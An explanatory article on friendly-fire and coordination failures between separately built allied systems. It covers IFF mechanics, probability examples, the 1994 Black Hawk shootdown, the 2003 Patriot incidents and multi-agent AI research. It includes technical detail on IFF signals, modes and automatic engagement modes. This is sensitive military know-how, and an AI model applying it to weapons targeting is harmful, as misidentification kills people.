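# Coordination failures between separately built AI systems of allied actors

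## Allied systems, shared pictures and friendly fire

Coordination failures between allied automated systems are accidents in which machines belonging to different owners on the same side harm each other or spoil a shared task. The danger is greatest in air defence, where a system may have only seconds to decide whether an approaching aircraft is friendly. The same problem arises at sea, on roads and among software agents that work for different companies. Each owner builds, tests and updates its own system, and the systems often interact for the first time when they are already in use.

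Suppose two allied states, A and B, guard adjoining sectors of a border with automated air defences. Each has tested its own system against thousands of simulated raids, and both systems meet their performance targets. B's controllers then send a returning surveillance drone through a corner of A's sector to avoid a storm. B's network records the new route, but A's network never receives it. A's radar detects a small, slow aircraft that is on no known route and has the same outline as an enemy drone, so A's battery shoots it down. An engineer who replayed the engagement on A's system would find no fault in it, and B's system also worked as designed. The drone was lost because the information that it belonged to B was only in B's network.

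American doctrine covers each part of this case. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) warns commanders that operations along the edges of separately controlled sectors "may create seams". It adds that many small US and allied drones carry no identification device and look similar or identical to hostile ones. The remedies it lists are mostly procedural, such as a dedicated communications line between sectors, liaison officers at air traffic control centres, and buffer zones.

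B could also have prevented the loss by giving A all its flight plans in advance, but it may have good reasons not to, since the plans show what B is watching and from where. Allies need to work out how much they can keep secret from each other while still operating their systems safely together. Most of the evidence comes from incidents involving human crews with automated equipment, including the US Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 and a shootdown over Kuwait in 2026.

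### Basic terms

Allied actors are states, services, agencies or companies that want the same outcome but own and control their systems separately. Two services of one country can qualify. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (1995), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the Army and the Navy had not fully considered how to integrate the friend-or-foe systems they had developed separately. Those systems could cost more than $4 billion and recognised only friends with compatible equipment.

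A track is a system's running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. Operators or software label each track, for example as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. A shared picture is the display or database that collects tracks from several sources, and a data link, such as Link 16, is the radio network over which military systems exchange them. The common state is the set of facts that are the same in every system when the systems act. A and B might have had a shared picture fed by a data link and still lacked a common state, because the new route had not reached A when A's battery fired.

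Blue-force tracking adds friendly units to the picture by having them report their own positions. Defense One's 2008 article *Blue force blues* describes one set, which consisted of a computer, a satellite antenna and a satellite-navigation receiver. Such reports help a commander know roughly where everyone is, but they help a gunner less because collecting and collating the positions takes time. A British government report quoted in the article concluded that this lag limits their use for identifying a target.

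Identification friend or foe (IFF) checks one contact at a time. The shooter's interrogator sends a coded radio question towards the contact. A transponder on a friendly aircraft checks the code and, if it is valid, sends a coded answer, which the interrogator matches to the track by the direction of its beam. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, describes the American Mark XII system in its chapter *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*. The encrypted question has four timing pulses and up to 32 data pulses at 1.03 gigahertz, and the answer has three pulses at 1.09 gigahertz. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend, but another chapter, *Avoiding Fratricide*, points out that silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since the contact may be a neutral or a friend whose transponder has failed.

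Rules of engagement, the orders that set when a crew or system may fire, determine how it treats a silent contact. The same chapter compares two defaults. An aircraft carrier is a single target of enormous value, so its defenders treat an approaching aircraft as hostile until it proves otherwise. Fighters defending a wide area, with further layers of defence behind them, treat an unknown aircraft as a possible friend until they have evidence that it is an enemy. Two allies with the same facts about a contact can therefore treat it in opposite ways.

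### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. Conflict is failure among agents with different goals, when the outcome could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when pricing programs keep petrol prices high. The loss of B's drone is miscoordination, because neither state gains from it.

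Allies rarely want exactly the same thing. Hammond and colleagues allow for this by including owners whose goals are close enough to count as shared. Their example is two self-driving cars on one road, where either owner would lose far more in a collision than they could gain by getting ahead. Allied air defences fit that description while they are operating, but less well when their governments negotiate over codes and flight plans, because today's ally may be hostile later and each side has a reason to withhold information. A shootdown can thus be pure miscoordination even though partly conflicting interests led to the secrecy that contributed to it.

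*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied conflict in a simulated town whose AI agents belonged to three organisations. A shared record blocked harmful actions, and it worked even when the organisation hosting the town cheated. Two of the paper's authors designed the underlying protocol. Allied agents that already try to avoid harming each other have less need of such enforcement. They lack information, or a convention that all of them follow.

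In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling to the left. A second type of model described each traffic scene, and the two trained copies chose what to do. Models without the special training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The researchers built the clash in on purpose and the model is now old, so the figures do not predict any real accident rate. They do show that training each system to follow its own country's convention can make the systems worse at coordinating with each other.

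More capable AI may solve much of this. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. Two agents that share a goal and can communicate have no reason to deceive each other, so one can announce what it will do and the other can follow. They make exceptions for split-second decisions and for settings where communication is too costly or privacy forbids it. Air defence between allies can meet all three conditions at once.

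Good results in separate tests are also weak evidence about joint behaviour. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and nine-agent teams to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point, and on a different task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. Much of the loss came from agents that kept to their own part of the job and did not fix problems elsewhere. Each team ran on one model under one operator, so the result applies to separately built systems only by analogy.

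### What one bit of identity is worth

A worked example shows how little B might have to reveal. Suppose that 90% of the contacts in A's sector are B's aircraft and 10% are enemies. A's sensor wrongly calls a friend hostile 10% of the time, and correctly calls an enemy hostile 95% of the time. The probability that a contact is friendly, given that the sensor has called it hostile, is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.09 / 0.185 ≈ 49%.

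The sensor correctly identifies 90% of friendly aircraft and 95% of enemy aircraft, but only about half of the aircraft it labels hostile are enemies, because friends outnumber enemies nine to one. In 1,000 contacts, it labels 90 of the 900 friends and 95 of the 100 enemies hostile.

Now let B's aircraft answer "mine" to 99% of A's questions, and suppose that enemies never manage to. Of the 90 friends that the sensor gets wrong, about 89 answer and are safe. The probability that a silent contact called hostile is a friend falls to

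0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.095) ≈ 0.9%.

The answer contains a single bit, either "mine" or nothing. B confirms that the aircraft is its own but doesn't disclose its mission or route, and A already knows the aircraft's position from radar. The arrangement also requires the two allies to have compatible equipment and shared codes.

The bit also changes which rules of engagement make sense. If there is a 49% chance that the target is friendly, firing is worthwhile only if letting an enemy through is at least about as bad as killing a friend. If the chance is 0.9%, firing is worthwhile unless killing a friend is more than about 105 times as bad as letting an enemy through. Carrier defenders might well fire in either case, while a patrol over a wide area would probably hold fire at 49%.

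All of this depends on the IFF equipment working. If A's interrogator fails unnoticed, or B's whole force takes off with the wrong codes, every friend appears silent. A contact labelled hostile then has a 49% chance of being friendly, but A's software still uses 0.9%. A would have been safer without IFF, because it would have known the odds were nearly even. Smaller failures also matter. If one in ten of B's transponders is dead and the rest work as before, the true figure is 9.4%, about ten times the one A's software uses.

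| Condition | Friends called hostile, no answer (per 1,000 contacts) | Enemies called hostile (per 1,000 contacts) | True chance of a friend | Chance A assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No IFF | 90 | 95 | 49% | 49% |
| IFF works | 0.9 | 95 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| One in ten transponders dead, unnoticed | 9.8 | 95 | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| All answers lost, unnoticed | 90 | 95 | 49% | 0.9% |

A can detect a total failure without access to any of B's secrets. It normally gets about 891 answers from 1,000 contacts, so if the answers suddenly stop, it should flag its own equipment as possibly faulty. A single dead transponder would barely change that count.

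The sensor's mistakes and the transponder's failures may also be linked, though the example treats them as independent. A damaged aircraft can lose electrical power and also come home low, slow and off its route, which makes it look more hostile just when it cannot answer. Pilots may also turn off their transponders deliberately. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* reports that several pilots told Office of Technology Assessment researchers they had switched off their Mark XII sets on entering enemy airspace in Vietnam, for fear that the sets would answer a query and give them away. If friends outnumber enemies nine to one and more than 11% of friends fail to answer, a silent contact about which nothing else is known is more likely to be a friend than an enemy.

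Forces can prevent such mistakes in two ways, by identifying whoever they encounter or by knowing where everyone is. *Avoiding Fratricide* cites a computer simulation of land combat in which friendly fire disappeared if forces had either perfect knowledge of the situation or perfect identification friend or foe (IFF). Perfect knowledge would require allies to disclose every position all the time, while perfect IFF would require them only to answer when asked. No real system achieves either, and perfect agreement is provably impossible over links that can lose messages.

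### Friendly-fire inquiries as evidence about AI

Friendly-fire cases are useful because the two sides' shared aim is seldom in doubt, and because governments often investigate them at length and in public. *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), for example, is a 104-page report on a February 1991 incident in which missiles from an American Apache helicopter killed two American servicemen and wounded six. It covers concerns about equipment failure and about whether the Army had tried to mislead Congress or had improperly released information to the press.

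Such inquiries can also show at which step of an attack the right information was missing. *Avoiding Fratricide* divides an attack into detection, classification, the decision to fire and the firing itself, and argues that a correct fact at any of these steps can stop the mistake. An attack by a machine can be divided into the same steps, and this is the part of the evidence that applies best to AI.

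The human causes of friendly fire apply less well to AI systems. In the chapter's review, almost all incidents came from deliberate but mistaken human decisions, and very few from mechanical malfunction alone. Fear makes people quicker to fire. In training exercises, air-defence gunners who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. An AI system need not have that weakness, though its designers can produce a similar effect by setting a low threshold for firing. It may also make errors that no crew would make.

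The automation in these cases is also older and mostly applied fixed rules, so investigators could work out afterwards which rule had produced a label. A model that has learned from data has no such list of rules, and its owner can change its behaviour with an update without telling the ally. The comparison is closest where equipment already identifies targets without a person. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that Patriot batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system can do this. They say it saves time and work but warn that it can lead to mistaken identity and friendly fire.

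The cases are few and are not a representative sample. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, reliable estimates of friendly fire exist for very few past conflicts. The count also depends on what investigators can detect. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave traces of uranium on whatever they hit, so a quick test could point to mistakes that might have gone unnoticed in earlier wars. Inquiries start from an accident and seldom record how often the same two systems met without harm, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Governments may also redact reports before publishing them, and passages on codes, radar performance and what one ally had told the other are among the most likely to be removed.

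## The Gulf War and the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

The 1991 Gulf War brought friendly fire to public attention in the United States and Britain. The Pentagon at first attributed 11 American deaths to friendly fire. It raised the figure to 35 in August 1991, after investigators tested for traces of American munitions, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*. That was 24% of the 148 American battle deaths, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Military writers had often put the usual share at 2%. The Gulf War share looked so high partly because Iraqi forces killed few Americans, and partly because the 2% estimate was too low. Casualty surveys from the Second World War and Vietnam point to 10% or more.

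The worst incident between allies came on 26 February 1991, when two American A-10 ground-attack aircraft destroyed two British Warrior armoured vehicles, killing nine soldiers and injuring 11. A minister summarised the British board of inquiry's findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1991). A British air liaison officer had meant the A-10s to attack Iraqi armour more than 20 km to the east. He testified that he gave the pilots a grid reference, but they denied receiving one. They worked instead from a description by the pilot of a departing F-16. The lead pilot examined the vehicles through binoculars from 15,000 and then 8,000 feet and saw no friendly markings. The Warriors carried fluorescent panels, which the crew of a later reconnaissance flight could see from 6,000 feet.

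The board recommended that controllers always give a position and that pilots always acknowledge it. It also asked for a study of better recognition equipment, which many people expected to solve the problem. The US Army planned to put a radio question-and-answer device on its vehicles within about five years. In *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (Garamone, 1999), an Army officer who managed a joint identification programme explained that this was because weapons could kill at longer range than their crews could recognise a target.

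The evidence for an equipment fix was already mixed. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced an Army analysis of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, which attributed 45% of them to poor coordination and 26% to misidentification. It also described a RAND study of 18 cases of friendly fire in mock tank battles. In half of the cases, the shooter needed only to know where a neighbouring unit was, and in a third, only where a single stray vehicle was. Only the remaining sixth required a device that could tell friend from foe.

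Aircraft were a better test of the equipment because they had carried IFF sets for half a century. Friendly fire brought down no coalition aircraft in the Gulf War. Three years later, in clear weather and while an American radar aircraft was monitoring the area, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters. TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* ranks the shootdown as the deadliest friendly fire incident involving US military aircraft since the Cold War.

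### The shootdown of 14 April 1994

Operation Provide Comfort began in April 1991 to protect Kurds in northern Iraq. American, British, French and Turkish aircraft patrolled a no-fly zone over Iraq north of the 36th parallel. Controllers aboard an AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) radar aircraft in Turkish airspace tracked and directed the traffic. An officer known as the Airborne Command Element flew with them and had the authority to stop an engagement. US Army Black Hawk helicopters carried people and supplies for the coalition's liaison office at Zakhu, just inside Iraq.

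GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation, and Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (2002) reconstruct the events of that day. Two Black Hawks entered the zone, checked in with the AWACS and landed at Zakhu. They carried American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The crews then reported that they were leaving for Irbil, a city deep inside the zone. About an hour after the helicopters entered the zone, two Air Force F-15 fighters arrived to search it for hostile aircraft. At about the same time, the helicopters entered mountainous terrain, and their signals faded from the AWACS screens.

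Two minutes into the search, the lead F-15 pilot picked up a low, slow contact. He queried it electronically, got no friendly answer and reported it to the AWACS. A controller there told him that nothing showed at that position. He then tried an encrypted query, which produced a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing. After he reported the contact again, a controller confirmed a radar return there but did not mention friendly helicopters.

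Each fighter then made one visual pass. The lead pilot looked for three to four seconds, compared what he saw with a book of silhouettes and decided that the helicopters were Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", which he later said meant only that he could see two helicopters. The lead pilot told the AWACS that he was engaging, made one last electronic check and fired at the rear helicopter. The wingman shot down the other, and all 26 people aboard the two helicopters died.

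### How the Army's and the Air Force's arrangements differed

Every aircraft in the zone had to set its transponder to a daily Mode I code. On that day the code was 42 over Turkey and 52 inside the zone. The F-15 pilots switched to 52 as they entered, but the helicopters stayed on 42. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept the Turkey code inside the zone and that nobody had ever corrected them.

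The wrong code probably mattered less than the president of the Air Force's accident board thought when he blamed it for the missing Mode I reply. Air Force analysts later found that, on some of the settings the lead pilot described, his equipment should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. The AWACS was receiving both kinds of reply from the helicopters at the time, and their Mode II code was correct. Leveson and her co-authors apply the analysts' finding to the encrypted Mode IV, but GAO's account concerns Modes I and II. The operation's airspace order named Modes II and IV as the main means of identifying friends, but the lead pilot had briefed his flight to use I and IV.

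Mode IV should have settled whether the helicopters were friendly. A valid reply requires matching secret codes on both aircraft, so an Iraqi helicopter should not have been able to produce one even for a second. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot reported a positive reply. Nine days later he told the board that it had lasted only a second and called it an anomaly in his equipment. He had acted on the absence of further replies, although a valid reply is much stronger evidence.

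The fighters and helicopters could not talk by radio because the helicopters were on the frequency for aircraft en route and the fighters were on the one for the zone. A shared frequency would not have been enough, because the F-15s used an anti-jamming system, HAVE QUICK II, that the Army helicopters lacked. Under the airspace order, F-15 pilots were to switch it off when they spoke to certain types of aircraft, but Black Hawks were not on the list. According to Leveson and colleagues, the task force commander testified that his staff had presented the separate helicopter frequency as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked HAVE QUICK. The measure made sense for the Army, but nobody adjusted the Air Force's procedures to match it.

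The same thing happened with the order of entry. The written rule barred allied aircraft from entering the zone until the fighters had searched it. Commanders had officially exempted the helicopters because they went to Zakhu so often, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. An F-15 pilot who knew only the rule would think a helicopter already in the zone was unlikely to be friendly. The daily tasking order gave no times for the Black Hawks, only the words "as required". The F-16 pilots had the helicopters' schedule because their squadron leader had gone out of his way to get it. F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters, while F-15s normally did not, and the F-15 squadron leader never asked for the schedule.

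The AWACS crew knew the helicopters had left Zakhu. Their computer had attached an H to the helicopters' track. When the signals faded, the computer kept moving the track at the last known speed and heading, but without the H. A surveillance officer noticed the loose H and sent the senior director an on-screen arrow asking about it. The director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. At his court-martial, he explained that a data link relayed the AWACS picture to commanders on the ground, so the crew did not want to show a helicopter whose position they no longer knew. They assumed it had landed. Removing the H kept a doubtful position off the shared picture but also removed the reminder that friendly helicopters were somewhere in the zone.

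The visual check was also flawed. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look like armed Hinds, and the F-15 pilots had never trained on pictures of Black Hawks with these tanks. The Army had supplied the training photographs, which showed its helicopters from the ground, as soldiers normally see them. The accident board found that the fighters passed too fast, too high and too far away for the pilots to make out American markings.

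The pilots also had no need to hurry. In most air-defence cases a crew has seconds to decide, but the mission director told GAO that these fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could leave the zone to the south. The airspace order required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, a rule officials had designed to slow such encounters. The pilots did not contact this officer directly. He overheard their exchange with the controllers but did not expect them to fire so soon.

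### Competing explanations

In an opinion that GAO reprinted, the board's president, Major General James Andrus, attributed the shootdown to a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force to its component organisations. As a result, the Army's helicopters never became a full part of the air operation, and AWACS crews did not routinely monitor them. The chain ended with the lead pilot's mistake and the wingman's failure to say that he was unsure. An Air Force task force blamed only two failures of crew performance, one on the AWACS and one in the fighters, and found no wider problem in the Air Force.

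GAO accepted the chain of events but thought the board had given too little attention to the F-15 pilots. About a week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from the Airborne Command Element to break off an intercept, and the operation's air director had reminded the F-15 detachment that the officer's word was final. Officials also described an unusually intense rivalry between the F-15 and F-16 communities. The F-16s had made the operation's only fighter shootdown, and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. The task force commander believed this contributed to the pilots' haste. The Defense Department replied that GAO's differences with the board would not have changed the board president's conclusions.

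In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, looked for a cause of the shootdown in ordinary working habits. He examined individuals, groups and organisations separately, then asked how they had interacted. He coined the term "practical drift" for the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures", as quoted in ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*. *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) adds that the change is unintentional. People who don't notice that they have drifted therefore have no reason to warn anyone else.

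The AWACS crews' handling of helicopters fits this description. The controller for en-route traffic was supposed to hand each aircraft over to the zone controller at the border, but he kept the helicopters because they usually stayed near the border for a short time and two handovers seemed a waste of effort. The habit caused no trouble until a flight of helicopters went deep into the zone and the controller responsible for the F-15s did not know they were there.

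Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached the accident as a problem of control. Her method, now known as STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from safety constraints, such as "weapons must not be fired at friendly aircraft". An analyst maps who is responsible for enforcing each constraint, from the commanders down to the pilots, and checks at every level what orders go down and what feedback comes back. Each controller also acts on a model of the situation, and a person who gives a sensible order on the basis of a wrong model can still cause an accident. On 14 April 1994 the models differed widely:

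| Who | What they believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| F-15 pilots | No friendly helicopters were in the zone | Two had entered about an hour earlier |
| En-route controller | The helicopters were near the border | They were deep inside the zone |
| Senior director on the AWACS | The helicopters had probably landed | They were flying to Irbil |
| Airborne Command Element | The pilots would ask him before firing | They did not ask |
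| Helicopter crews | One Mode I code served everywhere | The zone had its own code |
| Task force commander | All squadrons had the helicopter schedule | The F-15 squadron did not |

The commander's belief came from accidentally misleading feedback. He flew with the F-16s, whose briefings included the helicopter schedule, and when he rode in the helicopters as a passenger, the AWACS seemed to be tracking the flight.

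Snook attributed the missing handover partly to a broken computer terminal, which had separated two controllers who normally sat side by side. Leveson and colleagues dispute this cause, arguing that controllers kept control of the helicopters even when they sat together. Repairing the terminal might therefore have changed little.

### Which explanation could have predicted it?

All these explanations came after the accident, so a good fit with the facts is weak evidence for any of them. A fairer test is what a commander could have learned from each one on the day before the shootdown.

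The board's chain would have been of little use to him in advance, because investigators assembled it by working backwards from the missiles. Its starting point, the poor integration of Army helicopters, was visible beforehand, but nothing in the chain showed how serious it was. The discipline problems were a real warning. The previous week's incident, several near-collisions in the air and a safety meeting about them all suggested that the F-15 pilots might act too aggressively, but not that the victims would be friendly helicopters.

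Drift explains why nobody was alarmed. The operation had flown more than 50,000 hours over more than 1,000 days without a major accident, so local habits seemed safe. That record was weak evidence of safety, because if accidents happen at random at a constant rate, an operation that averages one every 11 months still has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 days without one. Drift also gives little guidance on where to look for problems, since people in every large organisation depart from the written rules, usually without harm. Some of the mismatches did not come from drift and would have remained even if everyone had followed the rules. The Army helicopters' radios resulted from procurement decisions, the exception to the search rule was official, and the written order itself omitted Black Hawks from the radio list.

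The control model also covers these cases, under what Leveson and her co-authors call "asynchronous evolution", in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. The model also suggests comparing the F-15 pilots' briefing with the helicopter crews'. An analyst could have done this in an afternoon and found that the two groups had different rules for entering the zone. However, the method can produce too many findings. An official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes, and a similar analysis before the accident might have produced a list as long, with no way to tell which entries mattered.

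The most specific warning came from the helicopter crews. In October 1993, according to an account by the mother of one of the officers killed, cited by Leveson and colleagues, the crews complained that fighter pilots were locking radar onto them too often. They asked for radios that would let them talk to the fighters, but got them only after the shootdown. Because each lock-on repeated part of what would happen in the accident, counting them would have given a commander a better measure of the danger than the accident record did.

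### What the remedies repaired

The explanations lead to different remedies. If the crews were at fault, they should be disciplined and retrained. The Air Force did recertify all its AWACS crews, but only the senior director faced a court-martial, which acquitted him. If discipline was the main problem, commanders must enforce the reporting rule, which the oral reminder a week earlier had tried and failed to do. If practice had drifted from the rule, the remedy is to check regularly what crews actually do, and sometimes to change the rule to fit a sensible habit. On Leveson's view, someone must be responsible for each boundary between organisations, and a change on one side must prompt a review on the other.

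Several of the first corrective actions directly fixed problems at such boundaries. Commanders put helicopter flight times in the daily tasking order, fitted radios that could reach the fighters, and required every aircraft to pass a Mode IV check before entering the zone. They also had white stripes painted on the helicopters' rotor blades. GAO did not evaluate whether these measures were appropriate, and one rare accident is not enough to measure their separate effects.

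The shootdown is a useful example for separately built systems because nearly all the equipment worked as designed, except for a broken computer terminal on the AWACS and possibly the IFF equipment. The Army and the Air Force had each made arrangements that suited their own flying, and over three years those arrangements had diverged at the points where the two services had to work together. This also explains how so many safeguards could fail at once, because the safeguards were not independent. The Army helicopters were outside the Air Force's normal planning, and that one fact affected their codes, frequency, schedule, handover and place in the pilots' training. Five independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in 100,000 encounters.

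Secrecy played almost no part in the shootdown. The two services belonged to one country and worked under one task force, and the schedule that one squadron leader had obtained was not secret. One line telling the F-15 pilots that two friendly helicopters would fly from Zakhu to Irbil that morning might have been enough, without the passengers' names or the purpose of the trip. Allies can therefore be willing to share a fact and still fail to get it to the system that is about to fire.

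The mismatches in codes, lists and unannounced exceptions apply almost unchanged to AI systems. Software can follow an outdated rule just as closely as a crew can, and an update to one ally's model can create a new mismatch. A program that deletes stale tracks would also repeat the AWACS crew's mistake of removing the symbol, unless its designers gave it a way to record "friend, position unknown". Rivalry, the wish for a first kill and a three-second look at a helicopter are human matters and less relevant to AI. Software could also compare two allies' entry rules every morning with very little effort, but only if both allies agreed to disclose them.

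Neither the board nor GAO could establish why Mode IV failed after the first second. The board listed five possible causes: the wrong setting in both fighters, faulty processing by their equipment, wrongly loaded codes in both helicopters, interference between two replies sent close together, and mountains blocking the signal. The Army's commander in Europe objected that no evidence supported the claim that the codes were wrongly loaded. Tests found no fault in the lead fighter's set. The wingman's set failed to display a test signal in Mode IV, but a later laboratory examination found no problem that would have affected its performance. One helicopter's transponder was destroyed. The other had been switched on, but investigators could not tell whether it had been fully working.

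It is also unclear why nobody on the AWACS acted on the helicopters' replies. The replies began to appear about seven minutes before the shootdown and were continuous for two minutes, until the fighters and helicopters were too close on the screens to tell apart. Testimony cannot settle the matter because the pilots and controllers gave much of it under threat of prosecution. The lead pilot had also forgotten to switch on his cockpit recorder.

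## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a computer made the first identification of aircraft, whereas in 1994 the F-15 pilots had misidentified two helicopters by sight. Within two weeks, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

### How a battery classified a track

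The US Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s to shoot down aircraft and later upgraded it to stop short-range ballistic missiles. In Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

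Two soldiers sat side by side in a control van, each with a screen. The radar tracked an object, and the computer compared features such as its speed, height and angle of descent with stored criteria for each type of missile. The battery also sent the object an IFF query. If the flight profile matched and the battery received no reply, the computer labelled the track as a missile and displayed the symbol for that type on the screens.

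What happened next depended on which of two operating modes Patriot was in. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot needed an operator's authorisation to fire, while in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to hit.

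Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide in the Tornado case. The British inquiry put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007) gives less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from when the aircraft was first labeled a missile to its destruction. These figures may measure different intervals, but even three minutes is a short time to find another source of information.

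### The loss of Tornado ZG710

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit the second, ZG710, just after it began its descent, killing the pilot and the navigator. The battery's crew had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings, lists eight contributory factors, which were spread across the American and British sides.

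The first was the computer's criteria, which programmers had made very broad to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. ZG710 was following the published speed and height procedures for its return, so other aircraft on the same approach may also have come close to matching the missile profile, with only their IFF replies to protect them. According to The Cove's article, the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF set.

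ZG710's IFF set had a fault its crew did not know about. Ground staff had checked the encrypted Mode 4 before the flight and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. A British air-defence unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had responded to any IFF interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that the cockpit did not always indicate. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft without IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

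The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the simpler unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used. The board linked the missing codes to the battery's isolation. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link and could not see the wider air picture. The board concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have stopped the aircraft from answering Mode 1 as well. It also thought a wider air picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

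In his MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) applied Leveson's control model to the case and concluded that the battery depended on a single source of identification, which failed. The Patriot's computer and its crew both relied on the same missing identification reply, so the crew's decision was not a separate check.

The aircraft and the batteries were also under different headquarters. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's Patriots. The return procedures did not account for the batteries' positions or the range of their missiles. The board thought ZG710 might have flown a different route if they had. The British commander who reviewed the findings added that every aircraft should exchange a test question and answer with a control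 authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should come on for every type of IFF failure.

The American account was narrower. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had fired in self-defence, within the rules and without negligence, and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among the causes. A working transponder would have prevented the loss, and tighter criteria or a different route very probably would have too. Which of these an inquiry names as the cause depends partly on which ally it expects to fix the problem.

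### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf after the battery's radar locked on to the jet. A Central Command spokesman told AP that the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the crew had left the battery in automatic mode while they took cover.

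The pilot believed he was facing an enemy missile system. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, quotes a pilot as saying afterwards, "We had no idea where the Patriots were". The same pilot said Patriot radars regularly locked on to friendly aircraft. Each lock-on was a small warning of the kind the Black Hawk crews had complained about in 1993. The battery and the pilots each had incomplete information about the other.

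The third incident happened on 2 April near Karbala, when Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to UPI (2003), he had written in his last email home that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his top concerns.

According to Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also identified the jet as a missile and decided that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the centre ordered a launch. The summary did not explain why an aircraft had looked like a much faster missile.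 It also found, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but it gave no details.

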